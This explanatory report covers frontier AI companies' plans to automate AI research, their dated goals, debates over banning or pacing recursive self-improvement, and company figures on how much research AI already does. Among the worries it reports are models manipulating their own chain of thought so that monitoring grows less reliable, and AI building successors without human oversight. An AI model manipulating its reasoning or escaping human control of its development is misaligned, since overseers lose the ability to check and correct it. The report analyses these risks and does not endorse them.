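# Company plans for automated AI researchers and proposals to ban AI that improves AI

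## What do "automated AI researcher" and "self-improving AI" mean?

An automated AI researcher is an AI system that can carry out large AI research projects by itself. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then help build the next ones. Both terms mostly concern a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI publicly aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Some lawmakers and campaigners want a full or partial ban on AI that improves AI. Whether such a ban would cover OpenAI's project depends heavily on definitions, and the companies do not use the terms consistently.

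OpenAI distinguishes its goal, an automated AI researcher, from a more modest one, an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that completes clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. By its own measurements, the company had reached that stage by September 2026. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, described the next step, the automated researcher, as an AI that handles entire research projects autonomously. Roughly, the researcher would divide a project into tasks itself, which people do for the intern. OpenAI adds that its automated researcher would work "under human supervision", and how much supervision it ends up having will matter a lot.

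### How a frontier model is made

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and the code that runs them. Training sets the weights. In pre-training, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text and other data. In post-training, the developer refines the model, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. A new generation usually comes from a new training run that includes many improvements to data, code and method. OpenAI describes much of its research as finding such improvements and getting them into a core model.

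To see how far AI has taken over that labour, one needs a list of what the labour consists of. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, published a first attempt in June 2026. The standard American catalogue of occupations, O\*NET, covers about 1,000 jobs but describes research computing in phrases too vague to be of use here. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the work of a frontier developer into more than sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. OpenAI has since used the six headings to sort what its own coding agents do. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by itself, for example by writing and running code.)

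Deciding means choosing what to work on and what to drop. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, gives the typical example of dividing limited computing power among competing research ideas. Design means turning the chosen idea into a hypothesis and an experiment that could test it. The next step is to build the code and the data. One employee of a frontier developer told the workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the practice settings in which future models train, which was far more than he could have made by hand.

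Running the experiment is hard because a large training run occupies many chips for a long time and things break. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's model, access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two to three days. After the experiment, researchers analyze the results. They might have to work out, for example, why a new model scored poorly on a benchmark, a standard test of ability. Finally, the team shares its findings, perhaps in a memo of key takeaways, to inform the next round of decisions.

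Toner and colleagues also divide the work by job. Research scientists form hypotheses, set priorities and interpret surprising results. Research engineers write the code, watch the runs and fix the bugs. AI began doing the engineers' tasks first. As of September 2026, people at OpenAI still set research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

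The six headings leave out raising money, hiring staff and buying hardware, all of which are needed to make a model. Epoch AI also concedes that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, which a list of human tasks would miss. For now, though, most of what people argue about falls under the six headings.

### Recursive self-improvement as a range

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an outline for legislation on frontier AI. One of its five principles is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (RSI). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, complains that people often treat RSI as a binary when it is a broad spectrum of activities. At one end are uses he calls mundane. Anthropic and its competitors have for years used AI models to make the mathematical operations on their chips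 more efficient and to write code for filtering data. At the other end is full RSI, in which models would build their successors, which would build theirs, with no human intervention or understanding at any step. Amodei thinks that AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon, and that any company that tried would be acting dangerously. He proposes that legislators draw a line between the two ends by requiring a waiting period before a much stronger model may help improve later ones.

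The argument suits Anthropic, which is already well inside the spectrum and would rather not see all of it outlawed, but the description is correct. Toner and colleagues found developers using language models at massive scale to filter training data, grade solutions to problems and assist in safety training, jobs that once needed human judgement. A rule against any use of AI that improves AI would cover all of these uses. Some people who want development to pause also accept the idea of a spectrum. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. He still calls the waiting period promising in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), and his complaint is that 60 to 90 days would be too short.

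Between the two ends lies most of what is new. Here agents write code and run experiments that people have chosen. Epoch AI offers a rough way to grade this middle stretch, rating each research task from 0 to 5:

| Rating | What AI does in the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task; a person drives and reviews everything |
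| 3 | Does large chunks under close human direction |
| 4 | Leads: completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises and approves |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI admits that the ratings are subjective, but the vocabulary has caught on. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), which is a point in this middle range.

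Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who has long doubted forecasts of sudden change from AI, thinks every task could reach level 5 without full RSI. Anthropic's chart put level 5 at 0 percent, and Narayanan reads that level as autonomy within single tasks, which is different from a model building its successor. He expects people to hand over whatever they understand well enough to specify as a task and keep the work in between, which is hard to formalise but still essential. In his view, a company could automate every listed task and still have people controlling the process. A closed loop would remove them, and he considers that loop a more tractable target for regulation than computing power.

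This seems right about the concept. That humans will keep doing the work in between is a prediction, and Anthropic's essay suggests it may be wrong, because judgement about what to research may be one more skill that models lack for a while and then acquire.

The companies themselves use these terms inconsistently. Anthropic's June essay reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a system that can design and develop its successor fully autonomously, and states that the company is not there yet. In November, Amodei used the same term for the whole process of using AI models to improve the next generation, which Anthropic has done to some extent for years. The terms therefore need an adjective to show which meaning is intended, and "full" is the one that most often makes this clear.

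### From Good's "intelligence explosion" to company reports

The idea of self-improving AI predates the AI industry. In a paper written in 1964 and published in 1965, I. J. Good, an early computer scientist and contemporary of Alan Turing, wrote that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion", after which "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". *RSI Is the New AGI*, a 2026 article on the sudden popularity of the term RSI (recursive self-improvement), credits Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with formalising the notion in the 2000s and 2010s. For most of that history, the subject was a hypothetical machine that redesigned itself. By 2026 it had also entered corporate reporting, and OpenAI now holds that frontier developers should be required to track their progress toward RSI publicly.

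Even full RSI does not automatically lead to Good's explosion, and participants in the Georgetown workshop disagreed at length about whether it would. Some expected each gain in automation to speed up the next, so that a productivity boost of perhaps 20 percent grew to tenfold and eventually a thousandfold. The same process could also fizzle if each further improvement took more research than the last one had saved. Others pointed to Amdahl's law, a principle from computer engineering that when one part of a process speeds up, the remaining parts limit the overall pace. This has happened on a small scale at Anthropic, where staff now produce code faster than colleagues can review it. Still others thought that progress would keep creating new kinds of work that only people could do. Toner and colleagues concluded that evidence may not settle the disagreement in advance, because each camp can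 explain away results it did not expect.

There was broader agreement on why automation might be dangerous. The workshop affirmed the worries that people would understand and control less of the research as AI did more of it, and that they would have less time to notice and respond to its results. Some hope that automated researchers would also work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems follow human intentions and values. Fortune (2026) reported that many safety experts doubt alignment would keep up as everything else accelerated. OpenAI shares the hope but accepts that it cannot assume safety will keep pace.

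### Three meanings of "self-improving"

Much confusion comes from the word "self". People use "self-improving AI" for at least three different things.

In the most literal sense, self-improving AI is a model that changes its own weights or code. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project on how to govern such systems, uses a similar definition, in which a system becomes able to improve its own architecture, training process or underlying code and uses the improved version to make further improvements. But OpenAI and Anthropic mostly describe a different kind of work. A model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends, so the model doesn't get better at research by doing it. Toner and colleagues listed this inability to accumulate skills among the weaknesses of AI systems at the start of 2026. An agent can keep notes, and it can also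 edit the tools and instructions around it, which is a limited form of self-modification.

A second meaning is that a model helps people build its successor, without itself being improved. This is the usual case at frontier developers today, and models can do much of the work. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents running on Claude worked on an open problem in AI safety, proposing hypotheses, testing them and sharing findings with one another. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, but did little else of importance. The companies' wording tends to obscure this distinction. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) describes AI systems as building "the next version of themselves", though the next version is a separate model and people are still heavily involved in making it.

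In the third sense, a model builds its successor alone. If each successor can do the same, the result is full recursive self-improvement (RSI). In TechRadar's *You would be able to say to it*, an Anthropic co-founder said a person would tell the system to make a better version of itself, and it would do so on its own. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent.

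The distinction matters when drafting a law. A rule that covered only models altering their own weights would not affect most current practice. A rule against AI helping to develop AI would cover the data filters as well as the agents. A rule against models building successors without human help would not currently stop anything that any company admits to doing.

OpenAI's automated researcher is hard to classify because human supervision puts it in the second category, but its ability to run whole projects brings it closer to the third. In a policy post, OpenAI says that agents doing several days' worth of research "is not recursive self-improvement", and that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement unless it can be done safely. But OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (2026) pairs the automated researcher with a search for "ways for people to remain part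 of the self-improvement loop". So the company expects such a loop but has not yet worked out what role people will have in it.

One of OpenAI's three published core goals is to "build an automated AI researcher," The Decoder reported. If a ban covers only full recursive self-improvement (RSI), OpenAI can pursue that goal part of the way and even endorse the ban's reasoning. If it also covers AI systems that do a large share of the work of building better ones, it would prohibit something OpenAI has publicly set a date for doing.

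## Which companies have said they will automate AI research, and by when?

OpenAI has given two dates for automating AI research: September 2026 for an automated research intern and March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. Anthropic's leaders also discuss automated AI research often, but they mostly forecast how likely it is and roughly when it might happen, without committing to make it happen. Other statements, including some about Google DeepMind and Meta, describe what a company's AI already does. The distinction matters because a company that announces a goal has decided where its money and staff will go, whereas people can forecast an event they dread.

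### OpenAI's two dates

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was planning for "quite capable AI research interns" by September 2026, which would use a large amount of computing power to speed up its human researchers (OpenAI, 2025). By March 2028 it wanted a system that could deliver larger research projects autonomously, which he also called a "fully automated AI researcher". Sam Altman, the chief executive, described this as the core of OpenAI's research programme. He first called the 2028 system "a legitimate AI researcher", and then a "true automated AI researcher" in his summary of the livestream on X.

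Pachocki said the dates might be quite wrong, and Altman said OpenAI had missed earlier goals "miserably". Altman also wrote on X, "We may totally fail at this goal", but said the public should know about it anyway because the possible effects were so large.

According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, Pachocki defined the researcher more fully as a system that would carry out larger projects with limited human supervision, from forming hypotheses to running experiments and writing up the results. The intern would come first, and OpenAI wanted it to show that it could complete whole packages of work and reliably propose follow-on experiments. Under Epoch AI's six headings, the 2028 system would do everything from design to communication. The definition does not specify who would decide which projects get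 computing power.

That computing power is a large part of the plan. Altman wanted these systems to run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Pachocki's account of progress helps explain the number. He measured models by how long their tasks would take a person, which he put at about five hours in October 2025, and he expected that time to keep growing quickly. One way to extend it is to let a model spend more computation thinking about a single problem. For a problem that really matters, such as a scientific breakthrough, he thought people should be willing to use entire data centres. So the word "intern" is a little misleading if it suggests one cheap assistant per researcher. (The $1.4 trillion in the headline is OpenAI's commitment for all its infrastructure, about 30 gigawatts of it, and most of that has other uses too.)

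Asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, Altman replied that the term had become "hugely overloaded". TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes him as saying he would rather have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and define what that means, than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. This goal is more concrete than most talk of AGI, but if OpenAI still has to define the researcher, it has considerable leeway in deciding whether it has built one.

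In September 2026, OpenAI declared that it had met its goal of building an AI research intern. The definition it used does not mention proposing follow-on experiments. OpenAI's agents may well be able to propose them, but the company could declare success without showing that they can.

### Same date, different wording

OpenAI has kept the date of March 2028 but changed its description of what should exist by then. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki (2026) restated the goal of an automated researcher in *Built for broad benefit* without giving a date. They used the date for a weaker claim, an "internal belief" that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research "in tandem with our own researchers". Read strictly, this is a forecast, and it would be much easier to satisfy than the original goal, since a laboratory could hand over a significant fraction of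 its research and still employ hundreds of researchers. They also wrote that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people should keep setting direction and making trade-offs.

By September, OpenAI was again giving March 2028 as its target for building an automated AI researcher. It reported "strong progress" and said the researcher would work under human supervision. In October 2025 it had described that supervision as "limited". OpenAI has since dropped the word without specifying how much supervision it means, which could be anything from approving every experiment to reading a monthly summary.

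OpenAI has probably not lowered its ambition by much. On the same day in September, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that he strongly expected the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He expected the systems of the next few years to "increasingly drive their own development", and thought that keeping people involved in the process would be harder than reaching recursive self-improvement. OpenAI seems to still expect to build what it described in 2025, but to have become more worried about it.

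In an interview with MIT Technology Review, which The Decoder reported, Pachocki said he trusted AI to carry out experiments but would not yet let it "take the reins and design the whole thing". The researcher, unlike the intern, has to do that design work, so OpenAI needs AI that can do it by 2028.

### The earlier plan for an automated alignment researcher

The Information described AI that does research to improve itself as a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI. Before OpenAI announced dates for automating AI research in general, it wanted to automate safety research. In 2022, it argued that it could probably build AI systems aligned well enough to substantially advance alignment research, even without fundamentally new ideas about alignment. Critics complained that the company often stated this belief but seldom explained it.

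In July 2023, OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment, whose first aim was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people, but dissolved it in May 2024, when both of its leaders left. OpenAI's safety researchers have since described the company's work as research into how to develop and deploy "AI capable of recursive self-improvement". The automated researcher it now plans would work on deep learning as well as alignment.

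The two aims may always have overlapped in practice. A system that can form hypotheses about alignment, write the training code and interpret the results can probably also do capabilities research, which improves a model's general abilities. Still, the change in the stated goal matters. In 2023 OpenAI proposed to automate safety research to cope with more powerful AI, whereas it now proposes to automate the development of more powerful AI and hopes the same system will also do the safety research.

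### Anthropic's forecasts

Anthropic's most aggressive forecast came from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, that AI might be "only 1–2 years away" from the point where one generation autonomously builds the next. That would put it between early 2027 and early 2028, possibly ahead of OpenAI's planned automated researcher and with much less human involvement. He called this an intuition and assumed only that it was at least somewhat correct. He reasoned that AI already wrote much of Anthropic's code and so was speeding up work on the next models, which would speed it up further.

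Jack Clark, the co-founder who put the chance at more than 60 percent by the end of 2028, is a bit more cautious than Amodei about timing. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* gives his estimate for 2027 as 30 percent. By Clark's estimates, it could happen within Amodei's timeframe but probably won't. In May 2026 Clark did not expect it that year, though he thought someone might show a smaller model training its successor from start to finish within a year or two. Frontier models would be harder because they cost much more and many people work extremely hard on them.

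In *Import AI 455*, an issue of his newsletter, Clark (2026) forecasts a system powerful enough that it "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". The forecast is about ability, so it would come true even if a company with such a system kept people in charge of it or chose not to use it to build a successor. Clark calls his view "reluctant" because the implications are so large that he doubts society is ready for them.

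Clark thinks AI can already automate large parts of AI engineering, and perhaps all of it. Research is less certain. In May he did not think AI could yet invent radically new ideas, but he doubts that it needs to. He says most progress in AI comes from taking a system that works, making some aspect of it bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing that. Ideas like the transformer, the design behind current language models, are rare. If AI can do the ordinary work, it can push the field forward without such ideas, only more slowly. The argument depends on whether the ordinary work includes choosing what to scale and which results to trust. Clark grants that intuition helps people pick the right experiments, but thinks AI can take over some of this as well.

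Landymore reports in *Risky Business* that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told The Guardian that humanity will have to decide by 2030, and perhaps as soon as 2027, whether to let AI models train themselves. Kaplan called this the "ultimate risk". Unlike Amodei and Clark, he was talking about whether to allow it, so his forecast assumes that someone will still be able to refuse.

Anthropic's official statements are vaguer. In May 2026, Axios reported that the Anthropic Institute, a part of the company, had claimed in a new research agenda that there were "early signs" of AI speeding up AI development. When the institute published its essay *When AI builds itself* in June, Clark described the timing as "in the near future", according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). The essay's timeline runs from the years when people wrote all the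 code, through chatbots, to today's autonomous agents. Its last entry, for the point where models build and train models themselves, is dated "20XX?".

Anthropic gives no date for full RSI because it presents it as one possible result of a trend, depending on whether the trend continues and what people choose to do about it. Progress might stall, perhaps because good judgement does not come from more data and computing power, or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely. It expects AI to do most of the development work while people set research directions and judge the results. But it also takes seriously a future in which models design their successors, computing power alone determines the pace, and people mostly oversee and check. The essay also argues that the world should have the option of slowing down, which would fit poorly with a target date for full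 RSI.

A company that describes a trend can avoid saying whether it wants the result. Anthropic contributes to this trend by choosing to delegate its own research to Claude and by publishing work on automated alignment researchers. Clark cites that work as evidence that the industry has made automated AI research its goal. The lack of a date is therefore weak evidence of how hard Anthropic is trying. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, who gave what seems a fair assessment of Anthropic's essay when he saw in it "some marketing" and some navel-gazing along with a lot of sincere belief.

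### Google DeepMind, Meta and the start-ups

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an agent for finding better algorithms. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up one operation in Gemini's training by 23 percent, which shortened the training by about 1 percent. This is a small example of AI improving the process that makes AI, at the end of the spectrum that Amodei calls mundane.

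Clark found DeepMind the most circumspect of the three largest developers about its plans. He quotes its position that "automation of alignment research should be done when feasible". DeepMind's timing therefore depends on feasibility, whereas OpenAI has set a date. DeepMind's statement also covers only alignment research, much as OpenAI's 2023 plan did.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that the company had begun to see its AI systems improving themselves, slowly but undeniably. In one example Clark mentions, Meta has used language models to write kernels for its own infrastructure. Kernels are the low-level code that maps mathematical operations onto chips. Other researchers have tried the same for the Ascend chips of the Chinese company Huawei. Kernels suit AI unusually well because a computer can check whether a new one is correct and faster, so success with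 them is weak evidence about the parts of research that have no such test.

Some start-ups were founded to automate AI research. Clark reports that one of them, Recursive Superintelligence, had just raised $500 million, and that another, Mirendil, wants to build "systems that excel at AI R&D". *RSI Is the New AGI* cites the analyst Michael Spencer, who noticed that the latest very large seed rounds, the first investments in new companies, went to start-ups with this focus. Clark infers from the amount of money invested that we should expect at least some progress. Perhaps so, but a start-up's stated goal is also its pitch to investors, who have funded many AI projects that did not work out.

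### Why companies want automated researchers

One reason OpenAI gives for automating AI research is that it would make advanced intelligence cheap enough for people worldwide to benefit. Much of AI research consists of finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. It is plausible that automating this work would lower costs, and AlphaEvolve is already an example. Whether people worldwide would benefit depends on what happens to the savings. Clark expects that demand for AI may continue to exceed the supply of computing power, and he doubts that markets would then direct the limited supply to where it does society the most good.

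In the October 2025 livestream, Pachocki said that OpenAI organises its entire research programme around speeding up scientific discovery and new technology, and that this may be AI's most significant long-term effect. Anthropic also expects that the skills of a system able to do AI research would carry over to other sciences. But it adds that no system, however intelligent, can find out what a drug does over decades of use without waiting that long.

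Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research if it focused on that, but that it doesn't because it considers recursive self-improvement (RSI) and automated alignment research more urgent. Someone who mainly wants new therapies or theorems might reasonably prefer the opposite order. To justify its choice, OpenAI has to argue that a better AI researcher will speed up other research later, or that the alignment problem cannot wait.

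That second answer is the most important argument for the project, and also the most disputed. The argument is roughly that AI systems are getting more capable whatever any single company does, and that making them safe requires knowing how the values they learn in training will carry over to new situations. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of this, and Pachocki thinks nobody is likely to develop one soon without more powerful AI. So researchers need AI systems that can test ideas, find mistakes and explore alternatives alongside them. He adds that past progress on safety has usually come from general progress in AI. His examples are reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Such monitoring became possible only once there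 were models that reasoned this way.

Trusting an AI system to work out whether people can trust AI systems is circular, but this doesn't defeat the argument, because people can check some research more easily than they can produce it. A more specific problem follows from Pachocki's own observation that current training methods improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than ones that are hard to measure. It is easy to measure whether a new model scores better on a coding test, but whether a model holds human values in situations nobody has tested is among the hardest things in the field to measure. If that pattern holds for automated researchers, they will get good at making AI more capable before they get good at making it safe. Pachocki also reports that OpenAI can rely on chain-of-thought monitoring less and less, partly because models have become better at manipulating their own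 reasoning.

Clark illustrates the risk by supposing that an alignment technique is 99.9 percent accurate and that each generation of models builds the next. If the errors multiply, accuracy after $n$ generations is $0.999^n$, which is about 95 percent after 50 generations and 61 percent after 500. The calculation is crude because it assumes that errors only accumulate, when later models or people might catch and repair some of them. To make those repairs, people would need to understand what had gone wrong.

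Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly is to defend against dangerous AI. Capable AI in the wrong hands, or acting on its own, could break into computer systems or help create pathogens, and he believes only powerful, aligned AI can protect against it. OpenAI's September post also mentions securing critical infrastructure. The need for defence justifies having strong models early, but it is a weaker reason for those models to take over AI research, unless there is no other way to have them in time.

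Competition is another reason, and Pachocki is blunter about it than companies usually are. He writes that OpenAI directs its research toward RSI because this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". He compares this to the company's decision around 2017 to seek far more computing power than it had planned, which its leaders believed was the only way to stay at the front and so have some influence on how AGI turned out. Competition probably explains the dates better than the other reasons do, because cheaper intelligence and new medicines would still be worth having a few years later, while a lead over rivals might not last.

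But every rival can make the same argument. If each developer must automate its research because the others will, then all of them will do it, including those who would prefer that nobody did. Pachocki seems aware of this. He stresses that he does not think the research community as a whole should greatly accelerate AI research, especially in the short term, and he wants companies and governments to coordinate on slowing down where needed.

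### What OpenAI says it does not know

OpenAI said in its September post that it had not worked out a safe way to reach "aligned, full RSI". As Fortune noted, the post appeared under the company's name rather than an individual employee's, which makes it harder to dismiss as one worried scientist's opinion. OpenAI had already described RSI in December 2025 as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it, according to Axios.

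In the same post, OpenAI lists the benefits of automated research but says they do not make "rapid RSI" an outcome it should necessarily pursue. It writes that whether and how to proceed should depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices. OpenAI has set a date for the automated researcher but not for full RSI, so it can consistently commit to the first while remaining undecided about the second.

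How reassuring this is depends on how separate the two are. In its September post, OpenAI calls progress toward "aligned RSI" important for its mission, so its reservation is mostly about how quickly and safely to get there. An automated researcher that works as OpenAI hopes would also remove many of the company's remaining obstacles to full RSI. In March 2028, OpenAI might have a system that can do most of the research but still lack a safe way to let it continue alone. It would then have to hold back when it had the most to lose by doing so. The company says it would slow down or stop if the risk became unacceptable.

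The table lists the main predictions and goals for automating AI research. "Date" is the date by which the speaker expects or wants this to happen.

| Company and time of statement | Kind of statement | Words used | Date | Degree of autonomy | Stated human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Dated goal; declared met in September 2026 | "AI research interns" | September 2026 | Well-defined tasks, some lasting a few days | People direct the work |
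| OpenAI, October 2025 | Dated goal | "fully automated AI researcher" | March 2028 | Larger projects, from hypothesis to write-up | Limited supervision |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Undated goal with a dated forecast | "a significant fraction of our research" | March 2028 | A share of the research | Staff work "in tandem" with AI |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Dated goal | "automated AI researcher" | March 2028 | Research on deep learning and alignment | Supervision, of unstated extent |
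| Anthropic's chief executive, January 2026 | Forecast | AI "autonomously builds the next" generation | Perhaps early 2027 to early 2028 | Full | None |
| Anthropic's co-founder, May 2026 | Forecast | "no-human-involved AI R&D" | End of 2028, with a chance above 60 percent | Full, as an ability | None needed |
| Anthropic's chief scientist, to The Guardian | Forecast of a decision | "ultimate risk" | 2027 to 2030 | Models train themselves | People decide whether to allow it |
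| Anthropic, June 2026 | Description of a trend | "Closing the loop" | "20XX?" | Models build and train models | Oversight and checking |
| Google DeepMind, quoted in May 2026 | Conditional aim | "automation of alignment research" | "when feasible" | Unstated | Unstated |
| Mirendil, quoted in May 2026 | Goal | "systems that excel at AI R&D" | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |

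## How much of AI research do AI systems already do?

AI systems now write most of the code at some leading developers, and they increasingly run and debug experiments. People still make most of the decisions about what to research and which results to trust, and no frontier developer reports that AI builds its new models alone. The effect on the speed of research is much harder to determine, because nearly all the figures come from the companies themselves and mostly measure what is easy to count, such as lines of code.

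### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI's figures from September 2026 mainly show how much its researchers use coding agents. At the start of the year, the median researcher used them only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference (the computing work of running a trained model) a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000, at the prices outside customers would pay. These figures don't measure what the agents achieved, because an agent can use as much inference on a failed approach as on a discovery.

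OpenAI also reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation, up from less than one before June. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so one agent running day and night would log three workdays every day. The total is therefore about what OpenAI would get if each researcher kept a single agent running around the clock, though Jungco (2026) observed in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* that the number may sound like three additional researchers. In practice, a growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once. OpenAI also calls everyone in its research organisation a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, so the figures cover a good deal of ordinary engineering.

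OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. This fits OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities, but planning would be a small share even if agents did much of it. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, and a decision to abandon a project takes far fewer tokens than the code for one.

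Some of the better evidence comes from everyday changes in how OpenAI's researchers get technical help. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also post less in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where they now ask those questions. Nobody set up the office hours to measure automation, so it would be odd for attendance to fall unless AI agents' answers were good enough.

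OpenAI has tracked the number of experiments per active experimenter since January 2025, and it reached a record in August. The number rose as Codex, the company's coding agent, became more widely used. But OpenAI's computing power also grew a lot over that time, and people with more chips run more experiments with or without agents.

OpenAI also tried to measure whether the agents succeed. It used an AI classifier to review past sessions, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent had completed it. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But over the last six months of the data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which is reasonable but probably excludes a lot of exploratory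 research, where it is often unclear for months whether something worked.

On this basis OpenAI declared that it had an automated research intern. OpenAI had defined the goal and taken the measurements itself, and it said it had succeeded "according to our measurements" without stating what success rate would have counted as a pass. The claim is probably true as worded, since an intern works under human direction, so the interventions don't contradict it. But a system that managed the longer tasks half the time would arguably qualify, and one that managed them a fifth of the time might too.

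### Code and productivity at Anthropic

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company was merging into its codebase as of May. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The company's leaders have given a figure of 90 percent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80 percent figure may be an undercount, because Anthropic cannot trace all of Claude's code and some of the remainder came from other automatic tools. It seems solid as a measure of how much code Claude wrote, but engineers still told Claude what to build and reviewed what it wrote.

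In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The amount had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code itself, and rose faster in 2026, when models began working alone for longer. This timing is strong evidence that AI caused most of the increase.

Anthropic concedes that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. One reason is that AI also gets used for less valuable work that people wouldn't have spent their own time on. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic lists the project among work that otherwise wouldn't have happened. The fixes were useful, but less valuable than what the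 engineer would have done in those four years.

To measure productivity more directly, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026. It asked how much they produced with Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which sensibly excludes the four-year clean-ups. The answers are still guesses, because few respondents had recently worked without AI.

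Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower, and cites METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, on how developers overestimate their gains. In METR's randomised trial from 2025, sixteen experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer on tasks where they could use AI, but afterwards believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools of early 2025 were much worse than those of 2026, so the slowdown means little now. The gap between the developers' estimates and their measured speed is more worrying for any survey of this kind. I would be surprised if Anthropic's staff were getting no speed-up, but a true figure of two could easily fit a median answer of four.

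Anthropic also measured how often Claude Code sessions succeed. On the most open-ended tasks, the rate was 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success only if Claude clearly completed the task without corrections, which is a stricter standard than OpenAI's, which includes successes that involved interventions. However, another copy of Claude judges the sessions. The tasks also change from month to month, and as people learn to avoid Claude's weak spots, its success rate will rise even if it hasn't improved. A 50-point rise is probably too large for this to explain most of it.

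Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though some disagree. Claude now also reviews proposed code changes before they are merged. Anthropic ran this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website.

### Two tests of research skill

Giving successive models the same task helps show how much they have improved, because usage figures can also rise when people use the models more. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about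 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

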